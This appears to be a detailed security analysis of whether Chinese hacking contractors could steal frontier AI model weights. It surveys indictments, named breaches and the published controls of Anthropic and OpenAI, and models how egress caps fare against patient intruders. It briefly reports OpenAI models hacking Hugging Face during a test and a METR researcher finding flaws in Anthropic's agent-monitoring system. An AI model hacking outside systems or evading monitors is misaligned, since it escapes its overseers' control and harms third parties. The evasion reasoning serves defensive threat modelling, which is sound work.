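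### Why contractors spread their efforts

i-Soon's customers were mostly local offices, which the U.S. Department of Justice says sometimes operate independently of one another. HarfangLab found that the provinces seem to divide up the world roughly between them, and that most of i-Soon's customers had little interest in NATO countries. A contractor with dozens of such customers does well to hold a broad stock of stolen data, because one bureau may buy what another rejects. It can also sell the same thing twice. In February 2017 i-Soon allegedly gave the police data from the mailbox of a Hong Kong newspaper executive, and in May it gave data from the same mailbox to the MSS.

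i-Soon charged by the inbox, and a firm paid this way earns nothing from months of failed work, so it makes sense to move on when a target resists. Competition probably adds to the pressure. Bernsen thinks i-Soon offered so many services partly to gain market share and even out an unstable income. Firms that bid for the same police contracts presumably have to keep their prices down, which leaves little money for difficult targets.

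i-Soon often broke in first and looked for a buyer afterwards. It would take a few documents as samples to show to customers, and some of the leaked chats hint that it kept dormant infections in networks in case somebody wanted them later. After stealing emails from the New York State Assembly in 2022, its staff allegedly offered them to several MSS branches, using a message from members of a banned religious group to attract interest.

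Other hackers split the stealing and the selling between them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* of Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai alleges that the two men and a former PLA member broke into technology companies, defence contractors, a law firm and a think tank between 2018 and 2020, and that Zhou sold the data or the access. According to the FBI, only some of the customers had ties to the Chinese government or military. Zhou allegedly used i-Soon to sell some of what Yin stole. Attacking many targets was cheap. The money-laundering charge lists about $466 in payments for rented servers between June and October 2019, though the group must have had other costs.

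### Who would pay for years of work on one AI developer?

A small firm is very unlikely to pay for such work itself. Even at i-Soon's highest price, it would have to sell 133 inboxes to cover the budget RAND gives for an OC4 operation. Weights are also hard to sell without a buyer arranged in advance. A contractor can show a customer three stolen emails, but a small sample of a model's weights is useless, and the contractor could demonstrate the model only after stealing all of it. Finding a buyer can also take time. Prosecutors allege that Yin took data from one defence company in June 2019 and that Zhou began selling data from that company in January 2020, a seven-month gap in which a stolen model could lose much of its value.

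A long campaign would therefore need a patient sponsor, and evidence suggests that provincial intelligence offices can be one. Another U.S. Department of Justice indictment alleges that Hubei's state security department had run officers and contract hackers together since at least 2010. Their targets were mainly political, but the hackers also compromised trade secrets. Three of the four defendants in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Chinese Nationals Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged* are officers of the equivalent department in Hainan, and the alleged campaign targeted intellectual property and infectious disease research. An AI developer could probably attract a similar campaign without a direct order from Beijing, but both of these campaigns were closer to state operations than to speculative ventures by private firms.

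The sponsor can wait to commit the money until a contractor has gained access. When i-Soon's staff allegedly tried to sell access to the inboxes of the large American religious organisation, at least one Chinese agency responded with "further interest and direction". A contractor that got a foothold at an AI developer by chance could also offer to sell it, and an agency could then pay for the difficult part of the theft. Some hackers may try even without a buyer. According to NCIS's *Joint Investigation Leads to Indictments of Chinese Nationals for Computer Hacking Campaign* (2025), Yin told an associate in 2013 that he wanted to "break into a big target".

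### Do a hundred weak attempts add up?

Suppose, for illustration, that contractors make 100 attempts on one developer and each has a 1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, meaning the result of one doesn't change the odds of another, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 63%.

Now suppose that success depends on a usable gap in the defences, such as a forgotten server. There is a 10% chance that the gap exists, and if it does, each attempt has a 10% chance of finding it. Each attempt still has a 1% chance of success on average. But the total chance cannot exceed 10%, however often the contractors try, because there is a 90% chance that there is no gap to find.

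| Attempts (invented example) | Chance of at least one success if attempts are independent | Chance if all depend on the same gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63% | Just under 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 10% |

In the second case, attempts beyond the first few dozen add almost nothing. Only a better attacker can raise the limit, by using gaps that the others can't, such as those that require a new zero-day.

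A hardened developer is probably closer to the second case. If all its employees must log in with hardware keys and nobody can get around them, the hundredth fake login page fails for the same reason as the first. i-Soon's failed attack on the Defense Intelligence Agency looks like an example, because its phishing emails to more than 100 accounts all led to the same fake sign-in page. If each email had even an independent 3% chance of working, i-Soon would have had about a 95% chance of getting in. The same defence probably stopped them all, although the agency's staff may just have been very careful.

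The 10% limit holds only while the defences stay the same, but companies install new software and hire new people, and researchers discover new flaws. If there were a fresh 10% risk of a gap each year, 100 attempts a year would give about a 41% chance of at least one success within five years, compared with about 5% for one attempt a year. Attackers therefore gain more from a large number of attempts if they spread them over time, because somebody is already trying when a gap opens. Yin and Zhou's group allegedly took advantage of such a gap in 2019, when it used publicly available code to exploit a known flaw in organisations that had not yet updated their systems.

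### Suppliers are a better target for volume

A developer's suppliers have different staff, software and habits, so attempts on different suppliers are closer to independent than repeated attempts on the developer. Suppose there are 50 suppliers, each with its own 10% chance of having a gap, and contractors make two attempts on each. If each attempt again has a one-in-ten chance of finding a gap that exists, the chance of getting into at least one supplier is about 62%, nearly as high as for 100 independent attempts on the developer.

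Breaking into most suppliers wouldn't help the attackers reach the weights, though. If only five of the 50 have useful access and the attackers don't know which, the chance of getting into one of those five is only about 9%. If they do know and make 20 attempts on each of the five, the chance rises to about 37%. These numbers are invented too, but they show why even a little intelligence about the developer could help a contractor more than many extra attempts.

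Real suppliers are not fully independent either, because many use the same products. VPNCentral's *China-aligned attackers use ShadowPad and proxy tools in Asia espionage campaign* reports that nearly half of one group's targets overlapped with a second group's. The security firm Trend Micro, which studied both groups, thought they had probably exploited the same flaws independently. A supplier that had patched those flaws would have kept both groups out.

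Access can also spread from one customer of a supplier to another. One of Yin and Zhou's alleged victims was a company with over 500 employees that ran email and other communications for its clients. In March and April 2020, the hackers allegedly used stolen customer logins to get into its network. An AI developer can inspect a supplier's security, but it can't do much about the passwords of the supplier's other customers.

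### When one group passes access to another

The strongest argument that volume threatens a hardened target is that a weak contractor only has to find an opening for a better team to use. According to SecurityWeek, the Justice Department said the contractors' indiscriminate approach left more systems "vulnerable to future exploitation by third parties". Those third parties could include state teams.

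There is some evidence that Chinese groups pass access to one another. Trend Micro's *The Rise of Collaborative Tactics Among China-aligned Cyber Espionage Campaigns* describes the clearest case, which involves Earth Estries (which many analysts equate with Salt Typhoon) and Earth Naga (Trend Micro's name for Flax Typhoon). Trend Micro does not attribute the hand-overs to a named company, though the FBI has connected Flax Typhoon's activity with Integrity Technology Group.

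In January 2025 Earth Estries got into a web server at a government agency in Southeast Asia, probably through an unmanaged machine. By March its tools were on several other machines on the network. From 18 March it tried several ways of installing ShadowPad, an implant that i-Soon also used, and one copy connected to a control server that Trend Micro had already linked to Earth Naga. Trend Micro saw a similar hand-over of access at a large mobile phone retailer in November 2024.

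ShadowPad alone would be poor evidence of a hand-over, because so many Chinese groups use it. The control server is better evidence, and so is the fact that ShadowPad arrived through a connection that Earth Estries' own malware had opened, with no sign that somebody else had hijacked it. The two groups might still share only a server or a supplier. Trend Micro also mentions that Unit 42 saw another Chinese group and an unidentified ShadowPad user in a single network session.

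These cases support the argument for volume less than they might seem to. Earth Estries had already done the skilled work of moving through the network before it shared access with another capable group, so this was not a clumsy firm finding an opening and calling in experts. In the i-Soon chats, too, the stronger provincial police break in and hand the access down to weaker local branches. i-Soon and Zhou allegedly sold access to their customers, but the charges do not describe a better team using it to get deep into a hardened network. The agency in Southeast Asia had an unmanaged machine and a vulnerable server, so it was probably not hardened. Trend Micro also thinks only a small circle of groups shares access in this way, because it has seen so few cases and the risk of exposure is high.

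### Noise helps the defender too

A large number of attacks could also overload a developer's security staff. If they have to investigate dozens of suspicious events a day, they may spend too little time on the one that matters. But a hardened developer's systems should block most crude attempts without anyone having to look at them. Unsuccessful attacks that are sophisticated enough to need human attention would be a bigger distraction, but weak contractors can't produce many of those.

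Noisy attempts also warn the defender. U.S. prosecutors point out that phishing emails are easier to recognise if they are sent repeatedly, which is probably why i-Soon's rules forbade sending them in batches. A failed attempt can reveal the attacker's servers or malware, which the developer can block and report to other companies. T-Mobile's engineers benefited from this when they recognised commands that Salt Typhoon had used elsewhere.

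Suppose that the defender in the invented example with 100 independent attempts instead learns from each failure, reducing the next attempt's chance of success by a twentieth. The chance of at least one success then falls from 63% to about 18%. In reality, defenders learn nothing from attempts they don't notice, and what they learn about one contractor's tools may not help against another's.

Passing access to a second group gives defenders another chance to detect the intrusion, because that group has to install its tools or log in from somewhere new. In late 2023, about a year before the hand-over at the retailer, Earth Estries apparently tried to bring Earth Naga into the same network. Trend Micro's software detected Earth Naga's tools and blocked them during installation. A state team that took over a contractor's foothold at an AI developer would run the same risk, and the contractor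 might already have been detected.

The warning may not reach the developer if the attack is on a supplier. A small supplier might not notice a failed attempt, or might clean up after a successful one without telling its customers. The developer could require its suppliers to report intrusions promptly, but they can report only the ones they detect.

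## Have contractors broken into well-defended companies?

Intruders have stayed in some software suppliers' networks for years. These suppliers and most of the other victims in this section had more reason than the average company to take security seriously, because they sold widely used software, made security products or worked for the US government. But nobody has published a rating of any of them on RAND's scale, and a company that sells firewalls may not defend its own network well.

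### Chengdu 404

Chengdu 404 advertised itself as a network security company staffed by elite "white hat" hackers, who test defences with the owner's permission. In 2020 US prosecutors charged three of its managers, Jiang Lizhi, Qian Chuan and Fu Qiang, over attacks on more than 100 victims since 2014. The charges are unproven. Security firms had tracked these attacks as APT41, a label that also covers hackers outside the company.

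The indictment describes one victim, "ECS #1", as a communications company based in Europe with popular software. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the hackers had malware on its computers by June 2015 and kept their access until at least February 2017. They viewed its source code and the certificates it used to sign software so that customers' computers would trust it. They also took customers' logins and used them to enter the networks of a US hardware manufacturer and a medical research organisation. They got into the research organisation in May 2018, 15 months after their last known access to ECS #1, so logins stolen from a supplier may stay useful long after it has removed the intruders.

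Risky Business, a security newsletter, argues that ECS #1 is TeamViewer, whose software lets people control a computer remotely. It also points out that hackers entered the network of CCleaner, a popular clean-up program, with a staff member's valid TeamViewer login. If the same people breached both companies, they used one supplier to reach another. But the link between the breaches depends partly on ShadowPad, malware that many Chinese groups use.

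In other attacks, hackers changed the supplier's product itself. A separate indictment of Zhang Haoran, a former colleague of Jiang's, quoted in The Record, alleges that the conspirators added malicious code to a software company's program, which the company then distributed to customers. Prosecutors say that Chengdu 404's hackers sometimes encrypted the malicious code so that it would run only on chosen victims' computers. An AI developer could receive such an update from a supplier it trusts, while thousands of other customers install the same file without noticing anything wrong.

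The longest alleged intrusion was at "ECS #11", which made an encrypted messaging service. It began by March 2015 and continued until at least January 2020, though the hackers may have lost and regained access. They took source code in 2015. By the end they had a program for extracting users' contacts from the company's servers and had run over four million queries to find accounts linked to phone numbers.

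These two cases are the best evidence that a contractor can be top-tier on its own. Jiang boasted that he was "very close" to the MSS, and he and an associate agreed that this protected him from the police. But the indictment alleges that the hackers' common goal was to make money, and it does not allege that MSS officers supplied exploits or helped with either intrusion.

The hackers' use of their access is less impressive. In late 2017 Jiang and a colleague were picking companies from lists on stock market websites, looking for matching ECS #1 accounts, and using the companies' computers to mine cryptocurrency. The colleague said it felt like playing the lottery. He also complained that he had spent a couple of days failing to take over the server that controls logins at a large Swedish retailer. In 2020 the group allegedly used ransomware against a charity that fights poverty. A team that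 wanted to stay hidden inside an AI developer would avoid mining and ransomware, because both attract attention.

Chengdu 404's best operations probably belong at the top of OC3. They are hard to place more precisely because the indictment does not explain how the hackers first got into either company or what defences they faced there.

### Did Yin Kecheng hack the US Treasury?

Zhou Shuai, the data seller described above, founded the security firm Shanghai Heiying in 2010, and the hacker Yin Kecheng used to work there, according to the US Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions China-based Hacker Involved in the Compromise of Sensitive U.S. Victim*. The defence company they allegedly took data from in June 2019 had over 400 employees, and its customers included intelligence agencies. One of the requests for data came from an internet address connected with Yin's personal account,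 a link that a careful professional would have avoided.

The US government also holds Yin responsible for a breach of the Treasury in 2024, but has not charged him with it. The South China Morning Post confirmed that the breach was not in the indictments unsealed in March 2025. The accusation appears in sanctions and in an FBI agent's sworn statement supporting the seizure of internet domains and a server account. Such a statement only has to show probable cause, which is much less than a jury would need to convict. None of these documents says that Zhou took part in the breach.

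The attackers got into the Treasury through BeyondTrust, one of its security suppliers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Sanctions Chinese Hackers for Treasury, Telecom Breaches*. They used a stolen key to BeyondTrust's remote support service to access Treasury employees' workstations and the unclassified documents there. The FBI thinks the intrusion lasted from about 2 September to 6 December, when BeyondTrust changed the key. BeyondTrust told the Treasury two days later.

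The FBI's evidence is mostly about payments for servers. The attackers used several rented servers, some of which belonged to an account opened on 29 September 2024. That account was paid for from the same source as two older accounts, and the FBI traced the source to an account in Yin's name, with his email address and phone number. This is good evidence that Yin controlled those servers. But the account was opened almost four weeks after the intrusion began, and it is weak evidence of who stole BeyondTrust's key. Yin could have stolen the key, bought it or received it from the MSS. The US Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon and Hacker Associated with Treasury* (2025) describes him as affiliated with the MSS. It is also unclear which company, if any, he was working for by the time of the intrusion.

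The two older accounts may matter more for judging his ability. The FBI links them to attacks on Citrix gateways from about July 2023 and on Ivanti VPN gateways in about December 2023 and January 2024. The Ivanti flaws did not become public until January 2024. If the FBI's dates are right, somebody using Yin's servers had a zero-day for a widely used edge device weeks before anyone could patch it. In 2019 his group allegedly used public code against a known flaw, so either Yin had improved or somebody was giving him better tools.

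According to the US Department of the Treasury, Zhou appeared in 2020 to be working from a list of requirements that "almost certainly" came from China's intelligence services. The list included telecommunications data, border crossings, and information on public servants and on people in the media and religious research. The examples given do not include weapons designs or source code, although the group allegedly searched one company's files for warship design centres and electromagnetic weapons. The list was for 2020, and an agency could easily add AI models to it.

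### Intrusions at security companies

The intrusions below have been attributed to groups linked to China. Some of the hackers may be contractors, but no published evidence ties any of the intrusions to a named company.

On 4 December 2018, analysts at Sophos noticed that a computer that ran a wall display was scanning the office network of Cyberoam, its subsidiary in India. The malware on the computer looked ordinary, but a login key left there led the investigators to a much more skilled operation. The intruders had used an overly broad permission setting to move from the office computers to the company's systems in Amazon's cloud. They had also installed a large rootkit that nobody had seen before.

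Sophos now believes with high confidence that this attack was a Chinese effort to gather information for building malware against network devices. It is the only documented attack on a Sophos facility. The mass attacks on Sophos customers' firewalls began about 16 months after it. The move into the cloud matters to AI developers because models often run on cloud machines, and an office network with poorly secured links to those machines can give attackers a way in.

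SentinelOne, a US security company, kept its attackers out. Its *Follow the Smoke* describes two attempts. In October 2024, hackers probed the company's systems, and its researchers detected and countered the operation. In early 2025, a related set of hackers broke into the firm that handled hardware logistics for SentinelOne's employees. That access might have let them tamper with laptops before employees received them, though nobody has reported that they tried. SentinelOne checked its hardware, software and infrastructure and concluded that neither attempt had compromised it.

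The attempts on SentinelOne were part of a campaign against more than 70 organisations between July 2024 and March 2025, according to Security Magazine's *Security firm targeted by China-linked hackers*. The hackers may not have tried very hard to get into SentinelOne in particular. Still, this is one of the few cases in which a well-defended company has described a failed attack.

F5 did worse. The company makes BIG-IP, which directs and protects network traffic for many governments and most large US companies. F5 learned on 9 August 2025 that hackers had broken into its systems, and disclosed the breach in October after the US Department of Justice asked it to wait, according to The Hacker News' *F5 Breach Exposes BIG-IP Source Code* (2025). The hackers had taken part of BIG-IP's source code and information about flaws that F5 had not yet announced.

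People whom F5 had briefed told Bloomberg, in a report carried by Insurance Journal, that the hackers entered in late 2023 through F5's own software. They said staff had left the software vulnerable and exposed to the internet, against the company's own advice to customers. The hackers then moved to the servers that run F5's virtual machines and did almost nothing for more than a year. Many companies delete their logs after about a year to save money, so if an intruder waits that long, the company can end up deleting the evidence of how they got in.

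F5 blamed a "nation-state" but did not say which one. The attribution to China comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, and a Chinese official called it groundless. In *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025), F5's security chief wrote that the company's controls had been "uneven", strong in some places and not in others. He also said there was no evidence that the hackers had altered F5's products or that anyone was exploiting the flaws they had read about.

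### BRICKSTORM

According to Bloomberg's sources, the hackers at F5 used an implant called BRICKSTORM. Google's security researchers had described it three weeks before F5's announcement, after investigating intrusions at US technology companies, law firms and others. Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025), in *Another BRICKSTORM*, found that the hackers had stayed undetected for 393 days on average. By then, logs from the first days were often gone, so in many cases nobody could tell how the hackers had entered, though they had used a zero-day at least once.

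The hackers put the implant on network equipment that cannot run ordinary security software, and probably collected administrators' passwords as the passwords passed through it. They used these passwords to reach the software that manages a company's virtual machines. In at least two cases they copied a whole virtual machine, such as one that stores passwords, and read the files from the copy without starting it, so its security software never ran. In one example they deleted the copy less than half an hour after starting to make it.

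They were also good at surviving an investigation. At one victim, they installed a new version of BRICKSTORM after the company had begun to respond, and set it to stay silent until months later. The researchers never saw the hackers use the same control domain against two victims, so a list of known domains would not have helped the next victim much.

This is much better work than anything in the i-Soon files. An overlap in group names is a reason to look for a connection to Yin, but it doesn't show that he, or any contractor, entered F5 or the other technology companies. According to the FBI agent's statement, security firms track the activity around Yin under several names, including Silk Typhoon and UNC5221, and Google uses the name UNC5221 for the main group behind BRICKSTORM. But Yoder and colleagues do not consider UNC5221 and Silk Typhoon to be the same group. Each security firm decides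 for itself which activity to group together, and one name can cover several teams that share tools.

### The stolen Microsoft key

In May 2023 a China-linked group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading email hosted by Microsoft. It had obtained one of the company's signing keys and could forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in, so it didn't need passwords. Security Affairs' *Chinese cyberspies obtained Microsoft signing key from Windows crash dump* reports that about 25 organisations were affected. A month after the intrusion began, a customer noticed unusual access to its mail and told Microsoft.

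Nobody knows for certain how the group got the key. Wiz's *Microsoft signing key compromise* summarises Microsoft's theory that the hackers stole a token from an engineer's device, which they had controlled since an earlier breach of Affirmed Networks, a company Microsoft had acquired. The token would have given them the engineer's access to a debugging server. That server may have held a crash dump (a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails) from the isolated network that Microsoft uses for signing, and the dump may have included the key by mistake.

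The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, was not convinced and found no definitive evidence of how the hackers had got the key, according to Vumetric's *Microsoft still unsure how hackers stole MSA key in 2023 Exchange attack* (2024). It also noted that the key dated from 2016 and that Microsoft should have retired it in March 2021. Retiring it then would presumably have made it useless by 2023. ITPro's *Microsoft slammed for "cascade of security failures" during 2023 email breach response* reported that the panel blamed a "lax corporate culture".

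### Which case is closest to stealing weights?

The first four cases in the table involve people whom US prosecutors have charged with hacking for profit, though the charges don't always cover the case listed.

| Victim | Route | Time inside | Loss | How it came to light | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECS #1, software supplier, 2015–17 | Not stated | At least 20 months | Customer logins; hackers viewed source code and signing certificates | Not stated | Managers of Chengdu 404, charged |
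| ECS #11, encrypted messaging, 2015–20 | Not stated | Nearly five years, perhaps with gaps | Source code | Not stated | Managers of Chengdu 404, charged |
| US defence technology company, 2019 | Web shell; first entry not stated | At least 10 days | Data that Zhou allegedly sold | Not stated | Yin and Zhou, charged |
| US Treasury, 2024 | Key stolen from a supplier | About three months | Unclassified documents | The supplier warned the Treasury | Yin, in an FBI statement and sanctions; no charge |
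| Cyberoam, 2018 | First entry unknown; then from office to cloud | Unknown | Unknown | Sophos saw a computer scanning the network | China, with high confidence; no company named |
| SentinelOne, 2024–25 | Probing from outside; a supplier | None | None | Its own researchers | China, with high confidence; no company named |
| F5, 2023–25 | Its own exposed software | About 20 months | Part of its source code; details of unannounced flaws | Not stated | A state, according to F5; China, according to unnamed sources |
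| BRICKSTORM victims | Mostly unknown; a zero-day at least once | 393 days on average | Source code and email | Investigations, some helped by old backups | Groups with suspected links to China |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Unknown; perhaps an engineer's account | A month of reading email; the key theft may be much older | Signing key; customers' email | A customer noticed | Storm-0558, linked to China |

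The F5 breach is probably the closest match overall. The hackers wanted the company's most valuable technical property, spent a long time inside the network of a company that sells security, and stole at least some of what they wanted. They also had to move from an edge device to internal systems, a step missing from the published accounts of Sichuan Silence and Powerock.

But source code is easier to steal than weights. Many engineers need the code every day, so companies keep it on internal websites built for downloading it. In several BRICKSTORM cases, the hackers logged in to such a site with an employee's password and downloaded the code as ZIP files. That should not work for weights kept at SL3. Part of the source code is also useful to a thief looking for flaws, unlike an incomplete set of weights.

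The Microsoft case better matches the stage at which a thief has to reach a closely guarded secret. Microsoft kept its signing systems on an isolated network, roughly as RAND recommends for weights at the higher security levels. If the company's theory is right, the hackers never had to enter that network because a copy of the key had already left it. AI developers should worry about the same kind of accident, such as a forgotten test copy of a model. However, a two-terabyte file of weights is too large to slip into a crash dump unnoticed, as a tiny key can.

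No published account of these cases describes hackers stealing anything close to a complete set of frontier weights. But the long dwell times are a problem for developers that rely on slowing the thief down. At one megabit per second, the two-terabyte file from the earlier example would take about six months to move out, and the average BRICKSTORM intruder had about thirteen. The intruder could spend half the stay finding the weights and gaining access to them, and still finish. Anyone monitoring the device the data leaves through ought to notice a steady flow for six months, but the BRICKSTORM hackers chose devices that nobody was monitoring.

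### What is missing from the public record

These cases are a poor sample of what Chinese hackers have tried. They leave out the most successful intrusions, because a victim that never finds the hackers has nothing to report. A SentinelOne researcher told The Register that the campaign against his company and others may have had more than the 75 known victims. Similarly, the 393-day average covers only intrusions that somebody eventually found, and those still running could be much longer.

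Most failed attempts are also missing from the public record, because few companies announce them and many never notice them. SentinelOne had a commercial reason to publish, since it sells protection against this kind of attack. Prosecutors sometimes mention failures, as they did with i-Soon, but they have little reason to list many.

Unreported successes make the success rate look lower than it is, unreported failures make it look higher, and we don't know which gap is bigger. Suppose the public knows of five successful intrusions at well-defended companies and five more remain secret. If Chinese groups made 20 serious attempts to get those ten successes, they succeed half the time. If they made 1,000, they succeed 1% of the time. The published cases would look the same either way, so an AI developer can learn from them that such intrusions are possible, but not how likely the next one is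 to work.

It is also hard to say which victims were well defended, because people judge a company's defenses differently after a breach. After each of the big breaches, somebody found an embarrassing lapse, such as F5's exposed software or Microsoft's old key. If any such lapse meant that a company was not well defended, then almost by definition nobody would ever have broken into a well-defended company. Large companies with capable security staff seem to have such lapses regularly, and patient attackers find them. A fast-growing AI developer should expect to have some too.

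The cases tied to named contractors probably also overrepresent careless people. The FBI could name Yin because it traced his payments for servers, and i-Soon's chief executive was just as careless with the company's domains. A contractor that avoided such mistakes would appear in the record only as another group linked to China, so the named companies may not be representative of the best ones. If some of the BRICKSTORM hackers work for a private firm, no public evidence yet identifies it.

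## How well defended are frontier AI developers?

Anthropic does not claim that it could stop a state trying to steal its model weights, and it says no other frontier developer could either. OpenAI has described many of its defences, but its main public account does not specify which outside attackers they are meant to stop. The two companies' documents are detailed enough to place Anthropic roughly on RAND's scale and show which kinds of contractor it has planned for.

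### Which attackers do they plan for?

Anthropic protects its strongest models under its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) standard, which is separate from RAND's SL3. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said the standard should protect weights from most non-state attackers, such as criminal gangs, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excluded state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company, sophisticated insiders (people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights), and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can build new attacks from zero-days.

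That last exclusion nearly describes a strong contractor. Sichuan Silence, which seems to have developed its own firewall exploits and had Chinese intelligence services among its core clients, might well be one of the ten. i-Soon would not be, because it had no exploits of its own. If i-Soon phished Anthropic's staff on speculation, as it did with many other organisations, ASL-3 should stop it. But if an MSS office hired i-Soon to attack Anthropic and supplied the exploits, the attack would be a state-sponsored programme aimed at the company, and ASL-3 does not cover those.

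Until May 2025, Anthropic excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It then widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they work for a state.

Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report's security sections, the company repeated that states with new zero-day attacks were out of scope and added that no frontier developer is currently secure against them. Anthropic cannot inspect its rivals' networks, and it has an obvious reason to say they share its weakness. But its admission about its own defences is against its commercial interest and is probably true.

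Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder. It keeps adding computers at providers whose security varies, and it thinks attackers are gaining from better AI faster than defenders are. It also points out that rivals have more reason to steal weights when other routes close, such as learning from a model's answers.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published its equivalent document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with new Californian and European rules. The security chapter lists protections for weights, training data and customer data. It treats insiders as a threat and describes how OpenAI screens, trains and monitors its staff, but it doesn't specify which outside attackers, such as criminals or states, the defences should stop. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic of the company's 2025 safety framework had already asked OpenAI to discuss which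 attackers it plans to withstand and which it does not, as Anthropic does.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers it aims to stop | Most criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies | Insiders; outside attackers not specified |
| Attackers it excludes | States that target it; about ten state-backed groups; sophisticated insiders | Not specified |
| Access to weights | A second employee must approve; staff use hardware keys and approved devices | More than one person must approve; multi-factor login; encryption; detailed logs |
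| Outgoing data | Limits on the transfer rate; clusters block outbound traffic by default | Restricted by default where models run |
| Outside standards | Tries to align with SOC 2 and ISO 27001 | SOC 2 audits and ISO 27001 certification |

### What the controls would stop

Anthropic's February report lists ten controls, several of which would defeat the methods i-Soon relied on. A fake login page captures nothing useful from an employee who signs in with a hardware key. A stolen login should also fail outside approved network locations, because Anthropic's sensitive systems reject commands from anywhere else. Employees' computers run only software the company has approved, so an implant sent by email should not start.

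The hackers behind BRICKSTORM would be harder to stop. They worked from network equipment inside their victims' networks, so a rule restricting access by network location might not have kept them out. Anthropic's list of approved programs might not have either, because it covers employees' devices. Anthropic also makes privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour, which limits the use of a stolen session, but an intruder who stays for a year can wait for the administrator to log in again.

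In October 2024 Anthropic also described some controls that it planned to add but had not committed to. It wanted to give researchers tools that don't need direct access to the weights, and to plant decoys, including fake model weights. A thief who spent months reaching a decoy would alert the defenders and gain nothing.

Anthropic's defences seem to be around SL3. It plans mostly for attackers in OC3, and its limits on outgoing data resemble a control that RAND asks for only at SL4, though RAND wants it in hardware. But OC3 also includes insiders, and Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from the attackers it plans for, so it falls short of SL3 as RAND defines it. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the controls work as described. OpenAI lists similar controls in less detail and could be at about the same level, but its framework gives too little information to tell.

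Both estimates also depend on how well other companies protect the weights. Anthropic offers its main models directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so its weights are presumably stored in data centres that it doesn't run. A thief could look for the least secure of them.

### Who has checked?

OpenAI says that outsiders have checked its security through SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an accountant tests whether a company's stated controls worked over a period of months, and ISO 27001 certification, which covers how a company manages security. Many ordinary software companies have both. They are useful evidence that OpenAI does what it says, but neither requires a test against an attacker with a state's resources. OpenAI also uses red teams, people who attack a system with the owner's permission, but its framework does not give their results.

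Anthropic has published more about its security but has blacked out important parts. In the August report, six of the ten controls have caveats that the public cannot read, and Anthropic does not show which six. It has a good reason to withhold them, since a list of gaps would help a thief, but outsiders can't tell whether the caveats are minor exceptions or serious weaknesses.

Somebody with access to the full report could judge. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee Anthropic, can ask for an outside review of the Risk Reports. thezvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report. A researcher from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did spend three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The researcher found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had fixed only some of them by August.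 A different system guards the weights, but the result suggests that outside testers would find problems in it too.

### The hardening of 2026

Both companies tightened their security considerably during 2026. Anthropic began in early April, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences and that its Mythos model was good enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

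Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so some clusters presumably allowed outbound traffic by default before the change. It also cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It did not say how many remain, so we can't compare that number with the low tens that some of RAND's experts wanted.

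That summer, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI immediately paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for work that could run code or reach the internet. Tests of Astra, an upcoming model, then revealed alarming hacking ability, and on 7 August OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its *Preparedness Framework*. A model at that level needs safeguards while it is still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stronger encryption and protection for the weights, and a pause on internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

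The changes covered much more than the weights. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes networks designed so that breaking into one program or service is not enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges. In mid-August, many research jobs had not yet moved to the new environment. These measures should make it harder for any intruder to move around the networks, but OpenAI designed them largely to contain its own models.

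### How much does a limit on outgoing data help?

A limit on outgoing data slows even an undetected intruder. Suppose an intruder has reached a one-terabyte file of weights and can send out 100 megabits a second. Copying the file would take about 22 hours. If the hardware lets out only one gigabyte a day, it would take 1,000 days.

| Rate of outgoing data | One terabyte | Two terabytes |
|---|---|---|
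| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 44 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 185 days |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 1,000 days | 2,000 days |

A thousand days is more than twice as long as the average BRICKSTORM intruder stayed hidden, and longer than a stolen model would stay valuable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so Chinese developers would overtake a model long before a thief who needed almost three years had finished stealing it.

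The cap needs some margin, though, because a thief could shrink the file by storing each number in the model less precisely. This might reduce it to a quarter of its size, with some loss of quality. Copying it out would then take 250 days, and the average BRICKSTORM intruder went undetected for 393 days.

The developer also has to send the model's answers to customers, which is a harder problem. Suppose, for illustration, that it sends 500 million answers a day, each about two kilobytes of text. That is one terabyte a day, as much as the weights, so any cap on the company's total traffic that let the answers out could not hold back the weights for long.

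The developer can instead cap how much data each group of machines sends out. If 1,000 groups share the work, each sends out one gigabyte of answers a day. A daily cap of two gigabytes would leave room for busy days, and a thief in one group could use the spare gigabyte to steal the weights in 1,000 days. But if every group has its own copy of the weights, a thief who controlled 100 groups could take a different part from each and finish in ten days. The caps therefore work only if breaking into one group doesn't make it easy to break into the rest.

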